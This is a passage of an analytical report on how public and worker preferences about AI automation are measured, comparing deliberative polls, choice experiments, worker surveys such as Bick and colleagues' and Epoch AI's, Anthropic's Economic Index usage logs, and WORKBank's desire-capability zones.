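Chang and colleagues describe their results as generalisable to each country's population. This is optimistic because only about 9% of the people YouGov first surveyed ended up deliberating. The participants resembled the control group on most proposals in three of the four countries, but everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in taking part. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how either group differs from people who weren't interested in a weekend of discussion about chatbots.

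Using AI to moderate a deliberation may worsen the bias in who attends. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), based on a representative survey experiment, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI and expected it to be of lower quality. These effects were weaker among people who see benefits in AI. If a forum about AI advertises that AI will run it, the people most suspicious of AI may stay away, and the results would then overstate public approval.

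The sponsor's choice of questions is harder to correct for, because people can only rate what the sponsor lists. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and it considers a topic suitable only if it affects a whole category of decisions, "not just a single product". That rule helps to explain why its forums produce principles rather than judgments about individual tasks. The guiding question in 2024 was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", not whether they should. Meta then concluded in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the public "supports a vision for personalized AI".

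Outside experts can vet the briefings, as they did for the six companies, but even a balanced briefing won't broaden the answers to a narrow question. It helps more to take the agenda from another source, such as a law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how Stanford polled 202 Americans and a separate group of 52 Coloradans in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. An assembly goes further by letting its members choose the issues, though forty people starting without an agenda have so far produced broad recommendations. Nesta's participants sometimes went beyond the agenda they were given. One asked why the government should automate consultations at all when it could find a better way to learn what the public thinks.

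*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* raises the deeper objection that a deliberative poll measures the will of a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one. The informed view is arguably the better guide for a decision such as whether to fund research on an AI tool. But a hospital that installs note-taking software will use it on patients who have not learned how it works, so the hospital needs to know what patients think both before and after a briefing.

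### A deliberation about tasks

Few deliberative exercises have asked about individual tasks, so here is a sketch of how one could. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know which of twelve nursing tasks to automate, from recording vital signs to changing a treatment plan. Ten of the tasks come from O\*NET, and nurses and patients nominate the other two so that the hospitals don't control the whole list.

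The hospitals recruit 96 nurses, 96 recent patients and 96 other taxpayers, plus a control group of the same size and mix. Everyone rates all twelve tasks on WORKBank's automation scale before and after the meetings, and says who should check the AI's work. The participants meet in 36 groups of eight. Nurses, patients and taxpayers meet in separate groups at first, because patients may defer to nurses, as Nesta's participants deferred to social workers.

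Each group discusses only four of the twelve tasks, so 96 people discuss each one. The eight tasks a group doesn't discuss serve as a comparison. If the general introduction has simply made people fonder of AI, their ratings will rise for all twelve tasks, whereas arguments about a particular task should mainly change the ratings for that task. The day lasts five hours, with an hour for the introduction, 45 minutes for each task, and an hour for the surveys and a break. Paying those who deliberate £20 an hour, the rate Nesta paid its online participants, would cost £28,800.

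If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, similar to the spread among WORKBank's raters, the estimated effect of deliberation on a single task would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, allowing for some influence among group members. That is precise enough to detect a meaningful change in opinion, but the hospitals would have to pool several tasks to compare nurses with patients. To measure how much the briefing affects the results, half of the groups could receive one written by the software's maker and half one written by a nurses' union. A third survey a year later would show which changes had lasted.

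Repeating the same process for all 844 tasks in WORKBank would take about 20,000 people, so researchers would have to use ordinary surveys to choose which tasks to include. The best candidates are tasks on which nurses disagree with each other or with their patients, or for which many people answer "don't know".

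## Checking what people say against what they do

People's answers about AI are stated preferences, even after a day of briefings and discussion. Economists distinguish these from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose when the choice has consequences. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that AI should stay out of people's finances, then ask a chatbot to go through her mortgage offer. Her revealed preference would apparently differ from her stated one.

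People who refuse AI in a survey don't have to pay more or wait longer as a result, so their answers may not show what they would choose in practice. But behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people want. People sometimes use AI when they would rather not, because a manager expects it, a deadline is close, or rivals who use it work faster. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 American employees. Where employers provided AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports it used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of those who did not strongly agree. People can also regret what they chose. Anthropic found that Claude users tended to rate conversations that might undermine their own judgment favourably at the time, but poorly once they seemed to have acted on them.

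### Serious work in the chat window

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found plenty of serious work in people's conversations with Claude. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks, and in surveys most Americans are uncomfortable with AI doing their taxes or handling their finances. The team, from Stanford's SALT Lab and led by the researcher who also led WORKBank, studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations on the consumer version of Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic sent the researchers the totals.

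One question sorted tasks by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake would do.

| Level | Definition | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Reversible, private, minimal impact | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Partly reversible or internal to a team, moderate impact | Updating internal documents | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo, or has a high internal cost | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
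| High-stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | A contract with legal liability | 12% |

The top two levels, consequential and high-stakes, add up to 56%, which Anthropic summarises as over half of Claude conversations. But the percentages exclude the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. As a share of all conversations, the top two levels come to about 37%, and high-stakes tasks alone to about 8%. The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low, since a delicate email meets it.

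A second question applied the Human Agency Scale. In 72% of conversations the human led and AI assisted (H4), and in 18% AI worked alone or nearly alone (H1 or H2). The share at H1 or H2 was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance. However, the definition of H4 given to Claude was that AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which is true of almost any chat in which the user has to explain what they want. The 72% therefore probably overstates how closely people supervise the work. What people did with the output is better evidence of supervision. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about ephemeral tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones, though some will have edited it later, where the researchers couldn't see.

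These findings conflict with the surveys less than they seem to. Someone who doesn't want AI to settle a legal matter can ask it to explain a clause without contradicting themselves, and much of what the study calls delegation is augmentation of this kind. Claude's users are also a different group from the public that pollsters interview. To show that people do what they say they would never do, researchers would need survey answers and usage records from the same people.

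The exact percentages are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until it agreed on all ten. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because ten conversations is a small sample and the team had used the same ten to improve the wording. Anthropic also warns that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

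The study also covers only chat, and how much control people keep depends partly on the product. According to Anthropic, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its tool for longer independent jobs, contains one human instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people in Claude Code typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

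### Workers who have AI and leave it alone

Not using AI is also a choice, and Gallup asked people why they made it. The table covers employees whose organisations make AI available.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worried about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
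| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Kemp points out that the two groups differ over ethics and usefulness, while many people in both worry about privacy. An ethical objection may be a matter of principle, and doubt about usefulness is an objection to performance, but the most common reason is neither. In *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), a contract administrator in Maryland says she uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own slides because "it took me time to hone up my skill". An employer who looked only at usage records might wrongly conclude that she needs training.

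About a quarter of the non-users had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, so some of the 39% who doubt its usefulness may never have tried it. The reasons also overlap, and someone who dislikes AI may agree with every objection on the list. So even if an employer fixed the privacy problem, far fewer than 43% of non-users might start using AI.

### Why users are more optimistic

People who use AI worry about it less. In Anthropic's Public Record, 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it. The figures for fear of becoming mentally dependent on AI were 46% and 62%. The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows a similar pattern among about 9,700 Claude users whose answers it could link to their usage. People who handed over whole tasks in more of their sessions were more likely to expect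 AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with others over the next year.

There are at least three explanations. People may learn from using AI that it is less threatening than they thought, enthusiasts may use it more (self-selection), or heavy users may already be benefiting and expect that to continue. Anthropic suggests both learning and differences in outlook for the first survey. For the second, it favours early benefits, since 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable.

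To test for self-selection, Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude.ai, since early adopters may be more enthusiastic, and the results barely changed. This makes it unlikely that early adopters alone produce the pattern. But someone who joined last month can be just as enthusiastic, and a programmer whose skills are in demand may both delegate more and worry less, regardless of when she joined. The usage data also can't show that delegation came before optimism, because they run from mid-May to early June, after the survey had opened. The analysis required at least five recent sessions, so it excluded people who tried Claude, disliked it and left.

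Education looks like a weak rival explanation for the gap in the Public Record. Heavy users are more often college-educated, but Anthropic found that worry about job loss rises with education, so education should make them more worried, not less.

Gallup's figures show the opposite pattern from both surveys. O'Brien and Sanders report that 18% of all workers thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI. According to Gallup, 41% of employees work for such employers, which implies a figure of about 15% for everyone else. Perhaps workers find AI reassuring when they choose to use it, but not when their employer introduces it. Employers may also adopt AI first where jobs are easiest to automate, in which case their staff have good reason to worry.

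Researchers can separate learning from self-selection by deciding at random who gets the experience. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to one or the other for five minutes regardless of their answer (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference held whichever partner people had first preferred.

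This is good evidence that experience changes preferences, though most of the change may not have been towards AI. The group sizes in the statistics imply that about 68% of those assigned to AI had already wanted it, so the conversation hardly changed the share choosing AI. Among those assigned to a person, that share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The before and after questions differed slightly, but many people seem to have expected a stranger to judge them and been pleasantly surprised. In a 28-day study of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

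### Making an answer cost something

Better survey instruments require people to give something up. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment in which about 1,500 Americans consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, with or without human oversight. Participants first say whether they would accept an AI system that does no better than the human alternative. The AI then improves in steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and up to 100% for those who still refuse. The step at which a person accepts is their switching point, and anyone who refuses every improvement counts as a "never-switcher". Chan and Kurtis measure switching points separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Friis and Riley did not separate these in their imagined AI. Participants also learn that the researchers will send the results to policymakers, which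 gives them some reason to answer seriously.

The switching points are still hypothetical, so the experiment adds a donation. The researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the field, and participants can cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double it. They earn a bonus of 75 cents for keeping it, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for changing it by $100. Doubling the donation therefore costs a participant 75 cents, and only one participant's choice will take effect. Someone who mildly opposes AI judges could afford this as easily as someone who finds them abhorrent, so the task can detect opposition but is a poor measure of its strength. Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the data in May 2026 and do not appear to have published results yet.

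Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, used real purchases to test whether people will pay for human work. Participants bid for a minute or more of play on small computer games, some made by people working with an AI coding agent and others by AI alone. Each participant named the most she would pay, up to a dollar, and a spinner then picked a price. If the price was below her figure, she bought the game at that price. This procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, encourages honest answers because the buyer's figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays. If she overstates it, she may pay more than the game is worth to her, and if she understates it, she may miss a bargain.

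In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, so knowing that a person had designed it added almost nothing to what they offered. This may not apply to the roles in which people most resist AI, because parents pay a childminder in large part for contact with a person, while players never meet a game's designer.

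The same method could show which tasks workers want to keep. The designers would have paid 41 cents on average to design a game rather than skip the task. But a finished game earned its designer about 37 cents, so most of the 41 cents may reflect the pay they expected rather than enjoyment.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites a finding from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments often don't differ much, so studies don't always need to use real money. But stated willingness to pay is only loosely related to other measures of what people value. *LifeVal* (2026) ranked everyday activities by what people said they would pay for AI help. Household spending, wages and people's feelings during the activity accounted for only about 40% of the variation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who wanted more automation were more likely to say they would pay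 something for an AI agent, but they did not offer significantly more. A high score for automation desire may therefore show that a product has customers, but not how much they would pay.

### A price for human service

Customers usually choose between offers rather than name a price, and a choice experiment imitates this by randomly varying the offers' features and prices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used one to estimate that users would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their chats. Trade-offs can also involve things other than money. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), Americans judging whether AI or officials should decide welfare claims would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for a decision one week faster.

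A firm could use customers' choices to estimate how much extra they would pay for a human. Suppose it charges $60 to prepare a tax return with AI and offers a human preparer for an extra charge. It randomly assigns 400 customers to four different extra charges, 100 to each, and gives both services the same guarantee against mistakes.

| Extra charge for a human | Choose the human | Choose AI | Log odds of choosing the human |
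|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 77 | 23 | 1.21 |
| $30 | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| $50 | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |
| $70 | 23 | 77 | −1.21 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the number choosing the human divided by the number choosing AI. They fall by about 0.04 for each extra dollar, so a straight line fits them well:

log odds = 1.61 − 0.0403 × extra charge

Customers split evenly when the log odds are zero, at a charge of 1.61 / 0.0403, or about $40. The typical customer therefore values human service at about $40, with a 95% interval of about $35 to $45.

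The line predicts that 31% of customers will pay for a human preparer if one costs the firm $60 more, and that 83% would choose one at no extra charge. About half of all customers therefore prefer a person but buy the AI service. A poll that left out the price would correctly find that 83% want a human, even though the firm's records would accurately show 69% using AI.

The $40 doesn't show why people want a human. Some may not trust the guarantee, which is a performance objection. The firm could test this by telling half of its customers, chosen at random, that AI makes half as many mistakes as its staff. If those customers' price for a human fell to $10, most of the original $40 reflected doubts about accuracy.

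Income also affects the answer, because a wealthy client with a mild preference may pay $70 when a poorer client with a strong preference cannot. A public service that used this price to decide who gets a human would favour wealthy clients. It could instead ask how many extra days people would wait for a human, though waiting is also harder for someone who needs the refund to pay the rent.

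## Measuring where AI is used

A tax firm can see from its own records how many customers chose its AI service. Nobody has such records for the whole economy, so researchers estimate use in two main ways. They ask workers which of their tasks they use AI for, or they sort people's conversations with one company's AI product by task. The two methods produce very different lists of what AI is used for most, so any comparison with what people want depends heavily on the choice between them. (Data on start-ups and research projects measure something else, the effort going into future uses.)

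### Ten tasks for every worker

For the most detailed worker survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) added questions about AI to a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They ran four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, reaching about 14,000 workers in total. By the last wave, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job.

Nobody could answer questions about thousands of tasks, so each worker typed in a job title, which software matched to an occupation. The survey then listed that occupation's ten most important tasks according to O\*NET. Workers ticked the tasks they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use AI. These answers give each task an adoption rate. The tasks are O\*NET's 2,040 "Detailed Work Activities". They are shorter than the task statements in WORKBank, and several occupations can share an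 activity.

These are some of the tasks from the two ends of the list:

| Highest adoption | Rate | Lowest adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents for technical information | 61% | Collecting specimens from patients | 0% |
| Preparing research reports | 61% | Taking patients' physical measurements | 0% |
| Designing integrated computer systems | 60% | Driving trucks or other vehicles at work sites | 0% |
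| Analysing data for trends | 58% | Telling customers what is on the menu | 0% |
| Keeping up with trends in an industry | 57% | Recording service or repair work | 0% |

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". About two in five tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% are above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. About 15% of occupations do exceed 70%, because a worker counts as a user if AI helps with any part of the job. So although 81% of computer programmers use AI, it may be helping each of them with only one or two tasks.

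Rates for single tasks are imprecise, as they were in WORKBank. The four waves produced about 55,600 answers on whether a worker uses AI for a particular task, or about 27 per task if spread evenly over all 2,040 tasks. With 27 answers, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 17 points. The zeros in the table may rest on as few as 20 answers. If 14% of the people who do a task used AI for it, about 5% of 20-person samples would still contain no users. The finding that no task exceeds 70% is more reliable, since chance makes measured rates more spread out than the true ones. O\*NET also groups the 2,040 tasks into 332 broader activities, which average at least 160 answers each, reducing the margin of error to about 7 points.

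The survey also misses AI that people don't notice, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey defines generative AI as technology that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT as an example. A nurse whose hospital software writes up her notes may not think of it as generative AI. Only 15% of people who prepare medical documents reported using AI for them.

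### Why a forecast is a poor substitute

Researchers without adoption data have often used exposure scores instead. Bick and colleagues compared six such scores with adoption across occupations. The best explained 53% of the variation, and the worst, from 2018, explained less than 1%. For tasks, they tested three versions of a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The share of variation in adoption explained ranged from 7% for the version that assumes the least capable AI to 44% for the one that assumes the most capable. Survey error can account for only part of the unexplained variation, because tasks ranked similarly by adoption from one survey wave to the next (correlations of 0.73 to 0.76).

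Predictions of AI use based on exposure are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. The predicted rate among receptionists was 54%, but the actual rate is 8%. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, the predicted rate was 28% and the actual rate 8%. Half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI for it, compared with a prediction of 28%.

The survey also found that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI at work, three times the predicted rate. This figure is hard to believe, partly because it is among the most extreme in a long list, and extreme results are more likely to contain large chance errors. Operators who fill in online surveys for small rewards also probably use computers more than their colleagues do.

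Exposure scores also depend on which person or model assigns them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading AI models rate the same tasks using the most common method. Average exposure differed between models by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. Asking the people who would be using AI is therefore a better way to find out where it is in use now.

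Even a perfect forecast of AI use for each task would be a poor guide to which workers use it. Differences between tasks account for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for a task. When Bick and colleagues also allowed for differences between workers, the figure rose to 44%, so some people use AI for most of their work while others with the same duties don't use it at all. People's wishes show a similar spread in WORKBank. Therefore, even if 40% of workers want AI for a task and 40% use it, they may not be the same people.

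### How much of the task AI does

Bick and colleagues asked whether people use AI for a task, so a "yes" could mean anything from fixing one sentence to handing over the whole task. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans how much of the task AI does. Their survey covered only ten tasks, chosen from O\*NET to represent common office work, but their sample is better. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, while Bick and colleagues used people who had signed up online to take surveys.

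Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports adoption rates across ten tasks, from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. But few people said AI does all or nearly all of a task. The share was 10% among people who design systems or software and below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. These shares are the closest figures to what WORKBank asked about.

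The two surveys roughly agree on how many people use AI at work. In Epoch AI's survey, 469 of 1,103 valid respondents did, or 43% before weighting. The surveys differ more on individual tasks. Epoch found that 46% of people who analyse data use AI for it, as do 39% of those who read work documents. The larger survey, by Bick and colleagues, found 58% and 61% for the nearest tasks. One likely reason is that Epoch asked everyone who does a task, while Bick and colleagues asked only people in occupations where it is among the ten most important tasks. A researcher who reads technical papers all day has more reason to use AI for reading than a shop manager who reads the occasional memo.

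Epoch's headline is that one in five workers now delegates to AI. This figure counts people who said that AI now does all or mostly all of at least one task that they *or their team* used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Several members of one team could each report the same change, and the coworker may have moved on to other work. Epoch points out that shifting a task to AI isn't the same as replacing a worker.

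Workers used 66% of AI's output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. These shares are lower than those Shao, Zhao and colleagues found in Claude conversations, where they couldn't see later edits. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that workers do a good deal of editing after the chat. About one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly series in October with 2,015 adults. It should become a good source on trends, but the wording of several questions changed, so comparisons with July are unreliable.

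### What Anthropic's logs count

Usage logs avoid faulty memory because they record what people typed. Anthropic's Economic Index is the longest-running public series of this kind, and its most recent detailed breakdown of tasks covers one week in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations each from the Claude.ai chat service and from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A program matches each conversation's text to the closest O\*NET task statement.

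Claude then sorts each conversation into one of five types, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation. The two automation types are "directive" conversations, where the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), and "feedback loops", where the user asks for something and then requests a change, such as making an email more casual. In the three augmentation types, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

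The table shows how the main figures have changed. Coding here means all computer and mathematical tasks, most of which are programming.

| | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, chat | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, API | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Coding, chat | – | – | 34% | 35% |
| Coding, API | – | 44% | 46% | – |
| Automation, chat | 41% | 49% | 45% | – |
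| Augmentation, chat | 56% | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Automation, API | – | 77% | – | – |

Most of the history comes from the January 2026 edition. In it, Anthropic (2026) also reported that fixing software errors was the most common task, at 6% of chats and a tenth of API records. Chat use has become more varied since then, while business use has stayed concentrated.

By August 2025 automation had overtaken augmentation, which suggested that people were starting to hand whole tasks to the chatbot. Three months later augmentation was ahead again, and Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the trend. The 53% for February comes from the trade publication PPC Land.

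People have less opportunity to intervene when AI runs inside business software than when they use it through chat. Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of API use as automation in August 2025, compared with about half of chat use. It later reported a sharp fall in the API share by February 2026, but this does not necessarily mean that businesses had given people more control. Much of the API traffic now comes from Claude Code, which splits one job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately in its index. PPC Land likewise attributes the fall to how workflows are classified.

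Even within chat, the automation figures depend on how automation is defined. On the Human Agency Scale, AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18% of the chats that Shao, Zhao and colleagues studied, while Anthropic's figure for automation the previous November was 45%. Some of the difference could be a real change over the intervening months. But the definitions also differ. If someone asks for an email, reads it and then asks for a more casual version, Anthropic classifies the exchange as a feedback loop, which it counts as automation. On the Human Agency Scale, the same person could easily be rated as leading the work.

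The results also depend on which product people use. In the June 2026 edition, which was still Anthropic's latest in mid-November, Claude rated from 1 to 5 how much it had decided for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for other long tasks. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the difference to people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A figure for "how people use Claude" therefore changes when customers switch products, even if what they want stays the same.

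### Whose work is in the logs

Many of the conversations the index sorts aren't about work. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves less than half for people's jobs. The index still matches the non-work conversations to occupational tasks, so they add to some occupations' apparent use of AI. Anthropic noticed that the average wage attached to the index's tasks had fallen partly because more people were asking about sports results and the weather.

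The conversations also overrepresent some kinds of work. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of American employment, but tasks from those jobs account for 32% of Claude chats and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of the workforce but account for 0.7% of conversations.

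Yin and Ogut used the same method with different sources of usage data to estimate how employment had changed since 2022 in occupations with more AI use. These occupations appeared to lose employment when the data came from Claude chats, but to gain it when the data came from Anthropic's business customers. After they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are closer to a cross-section of workers. They also considered a hypothetical $10 billion fund for retraining workers exposed to AI. If officials ranked occupations by platform use, 39% of the money would go to occupations that a ranking weighted by the workforce would not select.

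Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* uses a simpler version of the correction, dividing an occupation's share of Claude use by its share of employment. The ratio is 12 for writers and 0.7 for lawyers. The figure for lawyers is surprisingly low, given that half of the people who research laws and precedents told Bick and colleagues that they use AI for it. Lawyers may prefer other products, or Anthropic's software may be assigning their conversations to other occupations.

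A similar correction can work within one occupation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), analysing data takes up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, but also an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Relative to the time they spend on it, researchers use Claude for data analysis only slightly more than average.

### Why the sources disagree

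OpenAI and Microsoft have also sorted conversations into O\*NET's activities. OpenAI classifies each message a ChatGPT user sends, using the previous ten messages as context. Microsoft classifies whole Copilot conversations and can divide one among several activities. Bick and colleagues compared both datasets with Claude's data and their own survey, using O\*NET's 332 broader activities.

| | Worker survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
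|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activity | Directing an organisation's operations | Editing written material | Designing computer systems or applications | Gathering information |
| Its share of AI use | 4% | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Share of the ten largest | 22% | 53% | 46% | 61% |
| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The 46% for Claude isn't comparable with Anthropic's own 19%, because the 46% figure uses data from early 2025 and 332 categories instead of thousands of separate tasks. The three companies' data don't agree with each other either, with correlations ranging from 0.08 between Claude and Copilot to 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude.

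These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement because a few huge categories dominate them. A single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data. If we compare only the order of the activities, the correlations rise to 0.35–0.57 between the survey and the logs, and to 0.62–0.69 among the logs. The sources agree moderately well on which activities involve more AI use, but they hardly agree on the size of the differences.

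Some disagreement would remain even with perfect sorting, because a log counts conversations and a survey counts people. The number of conversations about a task is

people who do the task × share who use AI for it × conversations per user

Suppose 100 people in a town write research reports, 60% of them use AI for this work, and each user has five conversations a week about it. That makes 300 conversations a week. If another 2,000 people answer customers' emails, and 15% of them use AI for that work at the same rate of five conversations a week, they have 1,500. A log of these conversations would contain five times as many about emails as about reports, even though the people who write reports are four times as likely to use AI.

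The larger problem is that the software usually has no information about the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Many people in other occupations also edit. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause, O\*NET would treat the work as part of drafting legal documents, but the software files it under editing. If a researcher then uses O\*NET to infer occupations from activities, the lawyer's conversation counts as AI use by editors.

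Comparing ChatGPT's logs with what workers want automated could be badly misleading. In WORKBank, editors were among the workers who least wanted their tasks automated. The logs would seem to show heavy AI use in editors' work against their wishes, when much of the editing was requested by lawyers, managers and students.

Data on managers provide a check on this explanation. Managers made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Bick and colleagues would expect the same gap if managers did use Claude for management, such as planning a reorganisation, but the software classified those conversations as writing or analysis. In their survey, directing an organisation's operations is the largest use of AI, while in all three companies'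 data it is close to zero.

The same figures show a weakness in Yin and Ogut's correction, which uses an occupation's share of conversations as a guide to who is on the platform. That works for programmers, who are about 30% of Anthropic's respondents and account for a similar share of use, but not for managers. Reweighting can't move a conversation to the right occupation once the software has assigned it to the wrong one.

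Bick and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own index, and the design of their survey partly explains why it shows AI use spread more widely across tasks. Editing hardly appears in the survey because few workers have it on their list of ten tasks. The survey also counts a programmer who uses AI two hundred times a week to fix bugs the same as one who does so regularly but much less often. Logs correctly record the first programmer's use as heavier. Grouping tasks into fewer categories only partly closes the gap between the survey and the logs. With 37 categories instead of 332, the survey's correlation with both ChatGPT and Claude use rises to 0.54, but its correlation with Copilot use reaches only 0.21.

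### Choosing a measure

Adoption rates are the best starting point for comparing AI use with what people want automated, because they measure whether the people who do a task use AI for it. They also cover people who don't use AI, whom usage logs leave out. Like WORKBank, the adoption survey starts from the worker's occupation, and O\*NET links its task statements to the activities in the survey. Both surveys have few answers per task, so it makes sense to compare groups of related tasks.

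An adoption rate counts any help from AI, while automation desire is about AI doing the whole task. If half of workers use AI for a task but few want it automated, they may already have the amount of help they want. To find out, researchers also need to know how much of the task AI does, which Epoch has measured for ten tasks so far.

Logs are better for showing what one product is used for, how people divide work with it, and how quickly both change. They are a poor measure of how common AI is in an occupation. A result that comes only from a log is more credible if it also holds in a second company's data and after adjusting for the size of each occupation.

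Neither measure shows who chose to use AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, distinguishes automation ordered by management from experiments started by staff, but both would look the same in a log or an adoption rate. Epoch asks who pays for the AI that people use at work, which is a useful clue, but an employer may pay for a tool that staff asked for. Surveys could find out by also asking, for each task, whether the worker chose to use AI, was told to, or found it already switched on.

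## Testing whether deployment matches what people want

In WORKBank, Shao and colleagues also made the best-known attempt to compare what workers want with where AI is being developed and used. They concluded that start-ups are neglecting many of the tasks workers want automated. To judge whether their figures support this, we need to compare them with how the same start-ups, research papers and chatbot conversations would be spread across tasks if nobody took workers' wishes into account. The paper mostly leaves out this comparison.

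### The four zones

To find out what AI could do, Shao and colleagues recruited 52 AI experts: 25 doctoral students, 12 postdocs and professors, and 15 people in industry. At least two experts rated each task on how well current AI could do it, and others reviewed tasks whose ratings differed widely. Each expert rated an average of at least 32 tasks, many from jobs they had never done. The experts agreed moderately well (0.539 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

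Each task then has a desire score from workers and a capability score from experts. Splitting both into high and low gives four zones.

| Zone | Desire | Capability | Share of tasks | Share if desire and capability were unrelated | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% | 41.7% | Scheduling appointments with clients (tax preparers) |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% | 33.0% | Asking vendors whether materials are available (logistics analysts) |
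| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | 14.1% | Some work of technical writers and video game designers |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | 11.2% | Tracing lost baggage (ticket agents) |

The examples' zones are partly inferred, because the study lists the most and least wanted tasks without their zones. The vendor and baggage tasks both scored 1.50 for desire, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on the study, lists their occupations under the zones given here. For R&D Opportunity he names only occupations. Scheduling has the top desire score, and booking software has existed for years.

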